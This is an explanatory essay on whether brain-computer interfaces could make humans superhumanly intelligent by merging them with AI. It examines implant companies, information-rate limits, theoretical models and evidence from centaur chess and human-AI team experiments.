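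Memory stimulation comes closer to improving thinking. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients studied lists of words while software predicted from their brain activity which words they would later forget. A short burst of stimulation at those moments raised recall by about 15%. The stimulation helped the brain store the words but didn't write them into memory, and the patients' memory may have been impaired to begin with.

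### What the companies are building

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Many of the threads slipped out of the brain tissue of the first patient, Arbaugh, and Musk put the share of working electrodes at 10–15%. Neuralink made changes before the second patient's surgery, and 39% of that patient's electrodes worked. Tesla Mag reports a better signal in 18 of the 20 participants who came after Arbaugh.

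The published roadmap has three parts: increasing the number of electrodes from about 1,000 to 3,000, keeping the threads in place for longer, and inserting them straight through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so that surgeons no longer have to cut it open. Neuralink first inserted threads this way in a patient in June 2026.

Neuralink has a mixed record of meeting its own targets. Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025) quotes a plan for 20 to 30 more implants that year, and the company came close, with the total rising from three to 21 by late January 2026. Surgeons at one London hospital did seven of these operations in three months (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). But Neuralink also wanted more than 1,000 users by the end of 2026, as Webtekno's *Neuralink'in İlk ALS Hastası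 Sadece Beyniyle Video Oluşturdu* reported in 2025, and in November 2026 it had "30+ participants". Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* takes that figure from the company's announcement of a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device.

Other companies have made different trade-offs between signal and safety:

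- Synchron goes through a blood vessel, which RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив від Neuralink* describes as safer but mostly limited to clicks and simple choices.
- Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the surface of the cortex.
- Paradromics puts electrodes into the cortex, as Neuralink does. Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS* reports its first permanent implant in a person, a woman with motor neuron disease, with 421 electrodes and a transceiver in her chest.
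- In China, a team at Tsinghua University developed NEO, a wireless implant whose electrodes rest on the dura, outside the brain tissue.

Neurotech Reports, a trade newsletter, hesitated to call any of these companies a market leader in its 2025 survey, *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants*, because so few had revenue.

### Merge Labs: molecules and ultrasound

Merge Labs is the company most openly committed to joining people with AI. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company raised $252 million in its first funding round, in January 2026. OpenAI invested the most, according to The AI Report's *OpenAI Leads $250M Investment in Sam Altman's Brain-Computer Interface Startup Merge Labs*.

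SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the company as wanting to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", with ultrasound to carry information. Reaching more neurons with electrodes means putting more hardware into the brain, whereas ultrasound travels through soft tissue, and a single device could in principle cover a large region.

Ultrasound cannot easily detect a neuron's electrical pulse. One solution would be a molecule in or on the neuron that reflects sound differently when the neuron fires. Engineers would have to deliver the molecule to the right cells, keep it there safely, and make it respond fast enough to follow pulses that last about a millisecond. The skull is another obstacle because it absorbs and distorts ultrasound.

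Two of Merge Labs' founders, Mikhail Shapiro and Sumner Norman, had earlier worked on ultrasound recordings that predicted which way monkeys intended to move. Those recordings tracked blood flow, which changes over seconds. They are good evidence that ultrasound can read an intention, but they fall well short of the high-bandwidth link the company wants. Its launch plans include no measurements from a device that achieves such a link.

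OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* emphasizes a more natural way for people to interact with AI, which is closer to a faster link than to hardware that does part of the thinking. OpenAI also expects AI to accelerate the research. The more the project depends on that help, the more its success would look like a result of advanced AI, as in Kurzweil's forecast.

### No sign yet of a smarter healthy person

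None of the implant trials above shows that a device raised a healthy person's reasoning above normal. This is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because none of them tested for it. The participants had paralysis, speech loss or epilepsy, and the researchers counted words, clicks and errors. Neuralink lists two active trials and one upcoming trial, all for people with disabilities, and its list of updates since 2019 doesn't mention a test of reasoning. Researchers do pass weak electrical currents through the scalps of healthy volunteers, but that is a separate field and doesn't create a lasting connection to a computer.

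Some descriptions of these patients make the technology sound more advanced than it is. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, says that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant only reads his intention to move. Neuralink has tested a way for users to call up Grok, Musk's AI model, by thinking "Hey Neuralink". That could be very useful to someone who can't type or speak, but Grok would give the same answer to a person with a keyboard.

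A proper test would have the same healthy people work on hard problems with the implant and with an ordinary computer, using the same AI in both cases. Without the ordinary computer for comparison, an experimenter could easily credit the implant with what the AI had done.

### Counting neurons

The longest-running measure of progress is the number of neurons that scientists can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that this number had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. Suppose an implant today records 1,000 neurons and a serious merger needs a million. That thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. At the historical pace, the increase would take about 74 years, until around 2100. If the number doubled every two years, as transistor counts did for decades, it would take about 20 years.

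Neuralink's plans could be consistent with the faster pace. Going from 1,024 electrodes to 3,000 is about one and a half doublings, so if the new version reached patients in early 2027, three years after Arbaugh's surgery, the company would have doubled its count roughly every two years. If it took until 2035, the pace would be close to the historical one. Neuralink's implants still have 1,024 electrodes, matching the 1,024-channel chip design it published in 2021.

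Researchers have already recorded about a million neurons in a mouse (Demas and colleagues, 2021, *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution using light beads microscopy*). They used neurons genetically altered to glow when active, a window in the skull and a large microscope, and they sampled each neuron only about twice a second. So when recording reaches a million neurons depends heavily on whether one means in any animal under a microscope or in a person going about their day.

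Even a million would be only about one in 100,000 of the neurons in a human brain. The bigger problem is that recording neurons doesn't raise intelligence, even if a perfect scanner records every one. To make someone cleverer, a system would have to use the recording and get the result back into the brain in a form the person could understand. The recording trend doesn't measure progress on either step.

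The number of electrodes isn't even a reliable guide to how well a device reads brain activity. Arbaugh passed the Stanford volunteers' cursor scores after most of his electrodes had stopped working, and the 11.32 record came with better software on the same implant. Neighbouring neurons often carry overlapping information, so recording the thousandth may add much less than recording the tenth. But it may still add something. *The curse of dimensionality in motor cortex*, a 2026 preprint that Neuralink lists, found that the apparent complexity of the recorded activity kept growing as the researchers included more neurons. No one knows whether that extra detail would help anyone do more than move a cursor.

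## Would a faster link to a computer make a person superhumanly intelligent?

A faster link to a computer probably wouldn't be enough to make a person superhumanly intelligent. It would shorten the time a person spends getting information into and out of the computer, but most of the time spent on a hard problem goes to thinking, which the link wouldn't speed up. Supporters of merging have better arguments, and the most promising involve adding a part to the brain that does some of the thinking. These arguments depend on whether engineers could build such a part without first building an AI that didn't need the brain.

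### Bostrom's case against implants

Bostrom set out the main objections in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*. He starts with the risks of surgery, which include harm to thinking. In a study he cites, Parkinson's patients with electrodes deep in the brain did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. He thinks healthy people would need a very large benefit to accept such risks.

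This part of the case may weaken if surgeons get better at the operation. The electrodes in that study also went much deeper than the ones that read speech or movement from the cortex. And the risks matter more to whether healthy people will ever buy implants than to what an implant could do for someone who had one.

Bostrom also argues that healthy people already have very good interfaces. He puts the eye's capacity at nearly 10 million bits per second, sent to a brain whose visual cortex specialises in extracting meaning from them. He thinks a healthy person could get most of an implant's benefits more safely and cheaply by using an ordinary computer with their eyes and hands. Musk's complaint, though, is about slow output, and the figure for the eye measures only input.

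Bostrom then argues that extra input would not make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of it. Those parts include almost the whole brain, so the full upgrade would be an artificial brain, which is a human-level AI. Anyone who had one could run it outside the body, without surgery. Most of Bostrom's conclusion rests on this step, which treats the upgrade as all or nothing. The best replies to him start from the possibility that a partial upgrade might still be worth having.

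His last point, as *SRG 4* summarises it, is that each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no standard format, so copying thoughts directly from one brain to another seems infeasible. Computers can exchange files because their makers agreed on formats, but the firing pattern that means "landlord" in one person's brain would probably mean nothing in another's. Neuralink's transfer of a decoder between participants suggests that brains share some structure for movement. But people's motor areas all control much the same body, while people form their idea of a landlord from different experiences.

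### Ten bits per second

The best evidence on output comes from Zheng and Meister (2024). *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* collects nearly a century of measurements and concludes that people handle about 10 bits of information per second.

The information in a person's behaviour is measured by counting only differences that matter to the task. In typing, hitting a different key counts as a different action, but holding a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not. If a person might take any of several actions aᵢ with probabilities p(aᵢ), the uncertainty about which one they will take is the entropy, H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ). The information in the behaviour is I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. When someone performs a task without errors, that observer can predict every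 action, so H(A|C) is zero.

A fast typist who types 120 words a minute produces about ten characters every second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so she conveys about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to type random characters.

Fingers could be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder needed 5.5 seconds to memorize one.

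| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Information density times speaking rate | 39 |

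The results range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so "ten" is a rough order of magnitude. The input is far larger. One cone, a light-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion, roughly 100 million times the rate at which the person uses the information.

The size of the gap depends on where one measures. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that 10 billion bits per second reach the retina, a million leave it, and 10,000 arrive at the main input layer of the visual cortex. Even the lowest of these rates is a thousand times higher than 10 bits per second.

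Zheng and Meister predict that even with a high-bandwidth implant, Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second. A telephone can already carry that much, so they conclude that the implant would be wasted on him. They call the feeling of having far more to say than one can express "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if all of them are present at once, but a person can have only one at a time.

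Implant trials can test this prediction. The best laboratory results for hand movements are 10 to 12 bits per second, and Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 is in that range. If the prediction is right, cursor scores should level off not far above today's record, however many electrodes the next implant has. If a participant sustained 100 bits per second of deliberate choices, that would be strong evidence that the body had been limiting the brain's output.

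### What the number leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting those would give a far higher rate. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Conscious tasks are the ones that matter for a merger meant to increase intelligence.

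Estimates of how fast speech carries information also depend on what one counts as a message. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds and about 13 for the choice of words. This threefold difference would matter to somebody designing a speech implant, but it is negligible next to the megabit per second Musk hopes for, which is tens of thousands of times more than either estimate.

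A more serious objection is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the brain could contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that no behavioural test has picked up. The tests of perception don't rule this out, since the cuber still has to remember the cube and act on it later. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be thousands of times faster, because brains evolved to control bodies. The volume of mammals' brains varies several thousandfold, yet their main electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in every species. This evolutionary argument is suggestive, but nobody has measured such a stream directly.

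Jiang also points out that a decoder could pick up much more than a person means to say. While someone prepares a sentence, the brain may activate several candidate words, along with words they are reading or holding back. An implant that sent all of these would have a high data rate, but most of the output would not be the person's message. Somebody has to choose which words count, which takes time. Jiang therefore expects better implants to bring large gains at first, by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors, and much smaller gains later.

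Implant makers reply that even a slow signal can be hard to read. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle has an interest in the answer because he works for Paradromics, an implant maker, but the comparison is sound. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a device that needs no implant. Users managed less than 0.5 bits per second with it, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse. So there is a good case for implants with more electrodes for people who can't use a mouse.

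Angle's other reply is that people care about more than completing tasks. A blind, paralysed person could play a ball game through a camera and a robot by answering "left" or "right", but would miss everything that makes it fun. This is a good reason to give patients rich sensation and control, but it gives little reason to expect higher intelligence. Angle thinks that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster.

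Measuring thought in bits per second has a deeper limitation. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, warned against applying it carelessly in other fields. His theory deals with the whole range of messages that someone might send, whereas a psychologist usually cares about the one that they did send. Suppose a mathematician spends a year working out whether a conjecture is true. Her verdict is one bit, so by this measure she has been thinking at about 0.00000003 bits per second. The figure doesn't measure how clever she is or how much her brain had to do, but it does show that a faster link would have been useless to her, since she had only one bit to send.

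### A sixty-minute task

How much a faster link helps depends on how much of the work is moving information. Suppose a doctor working on a puzzling case spends 12 minutes typing searches, waiting for results and dictating notes, and 48 minutes thinking about what could explain the symptoms. A perfect link would eliminate the 12 minutes, so she would finish in 48 minutes instead of 60, which is 60/48 = 1.25 times as fast.

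If a fraction p of a task's time is spent moving information, a link s times faster speeds up the whole task by a factor of 1/(1 − p + p/s). A link ten times faster than the doctor's keyboard gives her a factor of 1.22, and a perfect link would raise that only to 1.25. To work ten times as fast, even with a perfect link, she would have to be spending 54 of the 60 minutes moving information. A paralysed man who spells out six words a minute may well be in that position, which is why an implant can transform his life even though it would do little for the doctor.

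A perfect link would change how the doctor works. She would ask the computer dozens of small questions that aren't worth typing today, and it would save her some of the 48 minutes by checking drug interactions or finding similar cases. This leads to the best version of Musk's argument. The table assumes that the computer's own processing takes no noticeable time.

| Who does the thinking | Total time with a keyboard | Total time with a perfect link |
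|---|---|---|
| The doctor does all 48 minutes of it | 60 minutes | 48 minutes |
| The machine takes over 40 of the 48 | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| The machine takes over all 48 | 12 minutes | Almost none |

When the doctor does all the thinking, the link makes her 1.25 times as fast. When the machine does most of it, the link makes the pair 2.5 times as fast (20/8), because typing then takes up most of their time. So Musk is right that slow communication becomes a bigger problem as AI improves. But the link helps a lot only if an AI can already do most of the doctor's thinking, and by then the machine supplies most of the pair's intelligence.

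### The dilemma, and a gap in it

This suggests a problem for anyone who expects a merger to produce superhuman intelligence. When a person and a computer are joined, the hard thinking happens either in the brain or in the machine. If it happens in the brain, the brain's speed and ability still limit the person, and the link brings a modest gain. If it happens in the machine, the machine must already be capable of superhuman thinking, so superhuman AI came first and the merger resulted from it.

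Thinking can't always be divided neatly between a brain and a machine, though the dilemma assumes it can. Most people can't multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, and a sheet of paper can't multiply at all, but a person with pencil and paper can do it. The paper holds the intermediate results, which people are bad at remembering. A merger might work the same way, with hardware that is useless alone but makes up for a specific weakness in the brain.

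That is a real gap in the argument, but the example of paper also shows how hard it is to exploit, because paper works well outside the head. For a merger to be the route to superhuman intelligence, someone has to find an addition that raises a person's ability enormously, works only when joined to the brain, and isn't a superhuman AI on its own. There are several candidates.

People can hold only a few things in working memory at once. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate of seven, plus or minus two. An implant that raised the number to 70 might let a scientist see connections that nobody can see now because no one can keep all the relevant facts in mind. The number of possible pairs of ideas would rise from 21 to 2,415.

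A person who could hold more ideas in mind would still have to compare them. According to Zheng and Meister, people pursue only one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Someone who could hold 70 ideas but compare only one pair at a time would have many more pairs to work through. Adding long-term storage looks even less useful. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who memorised at 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, whereas the brain's connections could in principle hold up to 50 terabytes.

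So the restriction to one line of thought may be the weakness most worth fixing, and nobody knows what causes it. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the cause. Zheng and Meister point to a model of simple decision-making that needs only 2,000 simulated neurons, and calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. They suggest that the restriction goes back to early animals, which had one body to steer and needed only one decision at a time. If the brain's wiring causes the restriction, extra hardware alone won't remove it. But an implant that bypassed the wiring might help a great deal, and this is the best reason to be less confident than Bostrom.

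In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed an "exocortex", an artificial extension that would integrate with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts do with each other. The brain would learn to use it through plasticity, its capacity to change its connections with experience, so nobody would have to work out in advance how the brain encodes information.

Reading is good evidence that this kind of learning can greatly increase what people can do. Writing is too recent for human brains to have evolved for it, yet after years of practice children can read without effort. But reading runs at only 28 to 45 bits per second, and memory champions, who have trained their brains about as hard as anyone, stay under 20. Plasticity lets a brain use new codes and tools, but there is no sign that it makes the brain much faster. This evidence comes from ordinary brains, though,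 and no one has tested a person with a working exocortex.

Bostrom would reply that hardware able to learn like cortex is already close to being an AI. If engineers can make one module that learns to reason alongside a brain, they can make a million and train them together without a brain. This may not be decisive, because the modules might depend on the brain for goals or common sense. Still, an exocortex is the route to superhuman intelligence only during a period when engineers can build good artificial cortex but can't yet make a mind from it alone, and surgeons can connect it to a living brain on a large scale. The longer the surgery takes to develop, the less likely such a period is.

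Sotala and Valpola also considered joining brains to each other. In the extreme case, two minds would become one, the reverse of the operation that separates the brain's two halves. Two linked scientists might combine their knowledge without explaining it to each other, and no AI would be involved.

The lack of a common format matters most here, and *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a self-described speculative essay, has the best answer to it. Artificial neural networks represent a word or picture as an embedding, a long list of numbers that places similar things close together. The essay suggests that brains do much the same, so a fairly simple mathematical transformation could translate between two brains, or between a brain and an AI. Bandwidth would then be the only fundamental obstacle, and people could download skills and knowledge.

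If the author is right, Bostrom's point about formats fails, because engineers would need only a translator for each pair of brains, not a standard format. But to build the translator, they would have to record a large part of both brains while their owners thought about the same things. They would also have to write precise patterns into the receiving brain to use it, which nobody can do, and the resemblance between brains and networks wouldn't solve that problem.

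Jiang argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner wouldn't teach the beginner to play, because the activity fits the pianist's own hands, muscles and history of corrected mistakes. Stimulation might speed up the beginner's practice but couldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether someone could receive facts or abstract ideas directly, and those matter more for superhuman intelligence than piano playing does.

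Even a link that translated perfectly between two brains might not produce a superhuman mind. If two scientists spend 60% of their working time explaining things to each other, eliminating the need to explain would make them 2.5 times as productive. For a larger gain, the link would have to let them have thoughts that neither could have alone. The two halves of one brain do something like this, but they grew together from before birth, and two adults who had thought separately for 40 years would start from a much worse position.

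### Kitamura's model

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues mathematically that implants alone can't keep people level with AI. Kitamura calls the natural brain's processing capacity Φ_H and the capacity that the hardware adds ΔΦ′. The total, Φ_H + ΔΦ′, has no upper limit because engineers can always add more hardware.

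The limit comes from consent. Kitamura assumes that any processing that decides whether a person's consent is valid must happen in that person's own brain. The brain also has to manage its exchange of information with the machine, and Kitamura assumes that this flow can't exceed the brain's capacity, so I_flow ≤ Φ_H. The amount of processing that can go into genuine consent, I_BMI, rises with both quantities:

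I_BMI = g(Φ_H, I_flow) ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H)

The right-hand side contains nothing about the machine. However powerful the hardware becomes, the person can consent to only so much.

Kitamura then assumes that AI ability grows exponentially. AI first overtakes the natural brain and later the person with an implant, after which only people who have added lab-grown brain tissue can keep up. The model gives no dates, but with exponential growth AI would soon pass even a high limit on what an implant can do. If an implant could raise a person to ten times the natural level and AI doubled in ability every year, the person would stay competitive for about 3.3 years (log₂ 10) after AI matched the natural brain.

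Much of this follows directly from the assumptions. Kitamura states the cap on flow without deriving it or citing a measurement, and doesn't specify what "capacity" means. The cap is plausible if it means the 10 bits per second of deliberate behaviour, but much less restrictive if it means everything the brain processes, including the large volume of signals from the eyes.

The cap also applies to consent rather than ability. Kitamura's own comparison of the methods gives implants unlimited processing capacity, yet the forecast that AI will overtake them depends on treating the cap on consent as a cap on capacity. The model supports only the narrower conclusion that people who insist on personally understanding and approving what their hardware does will fall behind AI, while people who let the hardware decide might not.

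Lab-grown tissue is exempt from the cap only because Kitamura counts it, but not hardware, as part of the user's brain. Sotala and Valpola would object that a well-integrated exocortex is part of the user's mind too. If Kitamura counted it that way, the same equations would remove the limit for hardware as well. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether a machine could become part of someone's own thinking, because Kitamura built it on the assumption that a machine can't.

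The idea behind the cap is still reasonable and resembles Jiang's point about choosing which words count. If a machine reaches a thousand conclusions a minute, the person joined to it can't check them all. She could approve general policies and leave the details to the machine, as a company director does with her staff. The pair could then work much faster, but the machine would be doing most of the thinking.

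## Does the human still add anything when the machine is the stronger partner?

A person can sometimes improve the results of a stronger machine, but this has been uncommon in experiments so far, and in chess the advantage didn't last. If the machine does most of the thinking in a merged pair, the merger raises intelligence only when the pair outperforms the machine alone. The closest evidence comes from chess tournaments and laboratory experiments in which people worked with a computer through an ordinary screen and keyboard.

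### Chess teams, 1998 to 2024

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. Such human–computer teams became known as centaurs. From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any software, hardware or helpers, so centaurs played against chess programs (engines) running without human help.

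The centaurs did well in the first tournament, where six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Hydra, a program on special chess hardware, entered on two machines, with 16 and 32 processors, and both were eliminated before the quarter-finals. The only engine to get that far by itself lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer. In one of their games, the engine's bishop was blocked by its own pawns. The commentator thought that if the grandmaster's side had foreseen this more than twenty moves earlier, the plan must have come from the human.

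Two amateurs using three computers won the Freestyle Chess Tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. Even the higher-rated of the two would expect to score only about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500, so their own knowledge of chess can hardly explain the win. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human's job was usually to choose which program to follow when the programs disagreed. The two amateurs were probably very good at making that choice.

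Engines caught up quickly. The second tournament, in 2006, had faster games, and four engines reached the eight-player final without human help, according to a list of past events in Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). A team running Hydra won the title and beat the centaur team Ciron in the last round (ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

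At the sixth tournament, in June 2007, an engine entered as Mission Control finished first of 112 entrants in the main event. About half the entrants let their engines play automatically, and five of the ten that qualified for the final were engines playing alone. Having a human player therefore made no visible difference to an entrant's chance of qualifying. But Vasik Rajlich, who had qualified as a centaur, won the final. He wrote Rybka, the engine that Mission Control was running.

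These tournaments didn't control for hardware. The centaurs of 2005 beat faster machines, which is good evidence that people helped. Mission Control's success is weaker evidence that people had stopped helping, because it had 32 processors when other well-equipped entrants had four or eight.

The last clear centaur victory in a strong field came in 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes 30 invited players from freestyle, computer and correspondence chess, who each had 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that Anson Williams and his team of helpers won by one point. Because the margin was narrow, it is unclear how much their own judgement contributed.

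A match between the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and the engine Stockfish is less useful for dating the change. Nakamura had help from an old version of Rybka and lost, but *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* says that his engine was about 200 rating points weaker than Stockfish and ran on a 2008 laptop. An engine that much weaker would score about 24% on average by itself, so Nakamura could have improved on that considerably and still lost.

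In 2017 an engine called Zor won a large freestyle event, with the best centaur in third place. However, in the computer-chess forum discussion *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias found errors in the official record of who had played as a centaur, so this result is also weak evidence. In 2024, Marginal Revolution reported that engines had for years been too strong for human help to make sense. Choosing between engines had become useful again because they now worked on quite different principles, but a program was making the choice.

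The advantage of adding a human to a chess program was clear in 2005, doubtful by 2007 and gone by 2024, though nobody can date its end precisely. The essayist Gwern, quoted in *gwern about centaurs*, says the era of centaurs, or human-machine teams, lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in the board game Go. Human players could still improve on the machines' chess at least eight years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, which is encouraging for a merger because it shows that a weaker partner can be useful. But the useful period was short, and the players didn't need surgery to get the benefit.

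### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of experiments on human–AI teams. They searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 they found, they kept 74 that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed on the same task. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

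They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary), with a correction for small samples. A g of −0.5 means the pair scored half a standard deviation below whatever it was compared with.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
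| Pair against the better of human or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was the stronger partner, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. A company that tests only whether its staff do better with AI will therefore see an improvement even when the AI would do better without them.

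One set of experiments shows the pattern especially well because it changed the task but kept the design, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

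The hotel reviews also show how little a weak partner may have to offer. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). This doesn't mean better teamwork could have raised the score from 69% to nearly 88%, because a review is either fake or genuine, and a coin toss is right half the time. By the same calculation, at least one of the AI and a coin would have been right on 86.5% of the reviews, so the participants had hardly more to contribute than the coin.

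The meta-analysis covers older systems. Its search ended three months after the release of GPT-4, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Newer AI may be a better partner because it can discuss a case with the user. But it also outperforms people at more tasks, and in the meta-analysis, adding a person lowered the score when the AI was the stronger of the two.

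### Can people learn when to trust the machine?

The poor results may partly reflect how researchers ran the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025; updated August 2026) re-analysed the same 74 studies. In a typical study, people completed 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback, and those conditions supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

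Pairs scored slightly above the better partner when they received feedback (g = 0.12) and below it when they didn't (g = −0.17). This difference was uncertain, with the evidence favouring an effect of feedback by only about 2.4 to 1. In studies where the AI also explained its answers, the contrast was stronger. Pairs averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, and the evidence favoured an effect of feedback by 21 to 1. Explanations may help people only if they can find out when the explanations are wrong.

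This result is promising, but the +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and its credible interval, the range in which the true value probably lies, runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. Because Berger and colleagues used the same studies, their analysis can't show how people perform with newer AI.

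In three studies that recorded every trial, people who had informative cues learned to side with the better-performing AI. That stops them from making the AI's results worse, but someone who always follows the AI adds nothing. To beat the AI, a person has to recognise the cases in which it is wrong.

It gets harder for the human to add anything as the AI improves. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 diagnoses by an AI and overrules ten of them. If she is right about six of the ten and the AI about four, the pair gets two more diagnoses right than the AI would alone. With a better AI, more of the disagreements will be her mistakes, even if she is as good a doctor as before. If the AI is right about seven of the ten and she is right about three, the pair gets four fewer right than the AI would alone.

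### Letting a formula decide

The doctor could also give her opinion and let a computer weight it. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often gives better results than either partner achieves alone. This suggests a better role for the human half of a merger, supplying judgements for the machine to weight.

A simple model shows how much this could add. Suppose a person and a machine each estimate a quantity, such as the price of a house. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the person's typical error is k times the machine's, the most accurate weighted average gives the person's estimate a weight of 1/(1 + k²).

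| Person's typical error | Best weight for the person | Reduction in the machine's error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the machine's | 50% | 29% |
| Twice the machine's | 20% | 11% |
| Ten times the machine's | 1% | 0.5% |

In this model, including the person never makes the result worse. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the machine gets better, and it shrinks further if both partners make the same mistakes. When the person's typical error is twice the machine's, the best weight for the person's input falls to zero once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5. When it is ten times the machine's, a correlation of 0.1 is enough. People and AI systems that learned from human writing probably share some mistakes, so a much weaker human partner may well have nothing useful to add, however fast the connection.

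The model covers only numerical estimates. It doesn't apply to a scientist who thinks of a question that the machine would never have asked.

### The bottleneck

People can also hold a machine back by being slow. In the 2021 essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav argues that as long as AI is weaker than people, the AI limits what a merged pair can do, but once it is better than people at most of what a task requires, the human becomes the limit. The machine has to wait for the person and may have to translate unfamiliar concepts into ones the person can follow. The pair would still be more capable than the person alone, but it might lose to an AI with no human partner.

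In the earlier example, the doctor with a perfect link still needed eight minutes for the case, all spent on her own thinking. A rival clinic that let its AI work alone would finish almost immediately. The doctor's clinic could compete only if those eight minutes improved the diagnosis enough to justify the wait.

Chess offers some support for this. One engine playing without a human partner reached the quarter-finals in 2005. Four reached the final in 2006, when the games were faster, although engines had also improved by then. Nickel reported in 2007 that many players wanted longer games, mainly because the extra time might give people a better chance to contribute.

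Milford made the economic version of the argument in a 2017 essay for The Conversation. He compared merged pairs to workplaces where automation first creates jobs and later removes them as the machines improve. People might at first handle what the AI can't, such as decisions that depend on context, but there could be less and less reason to include a human.

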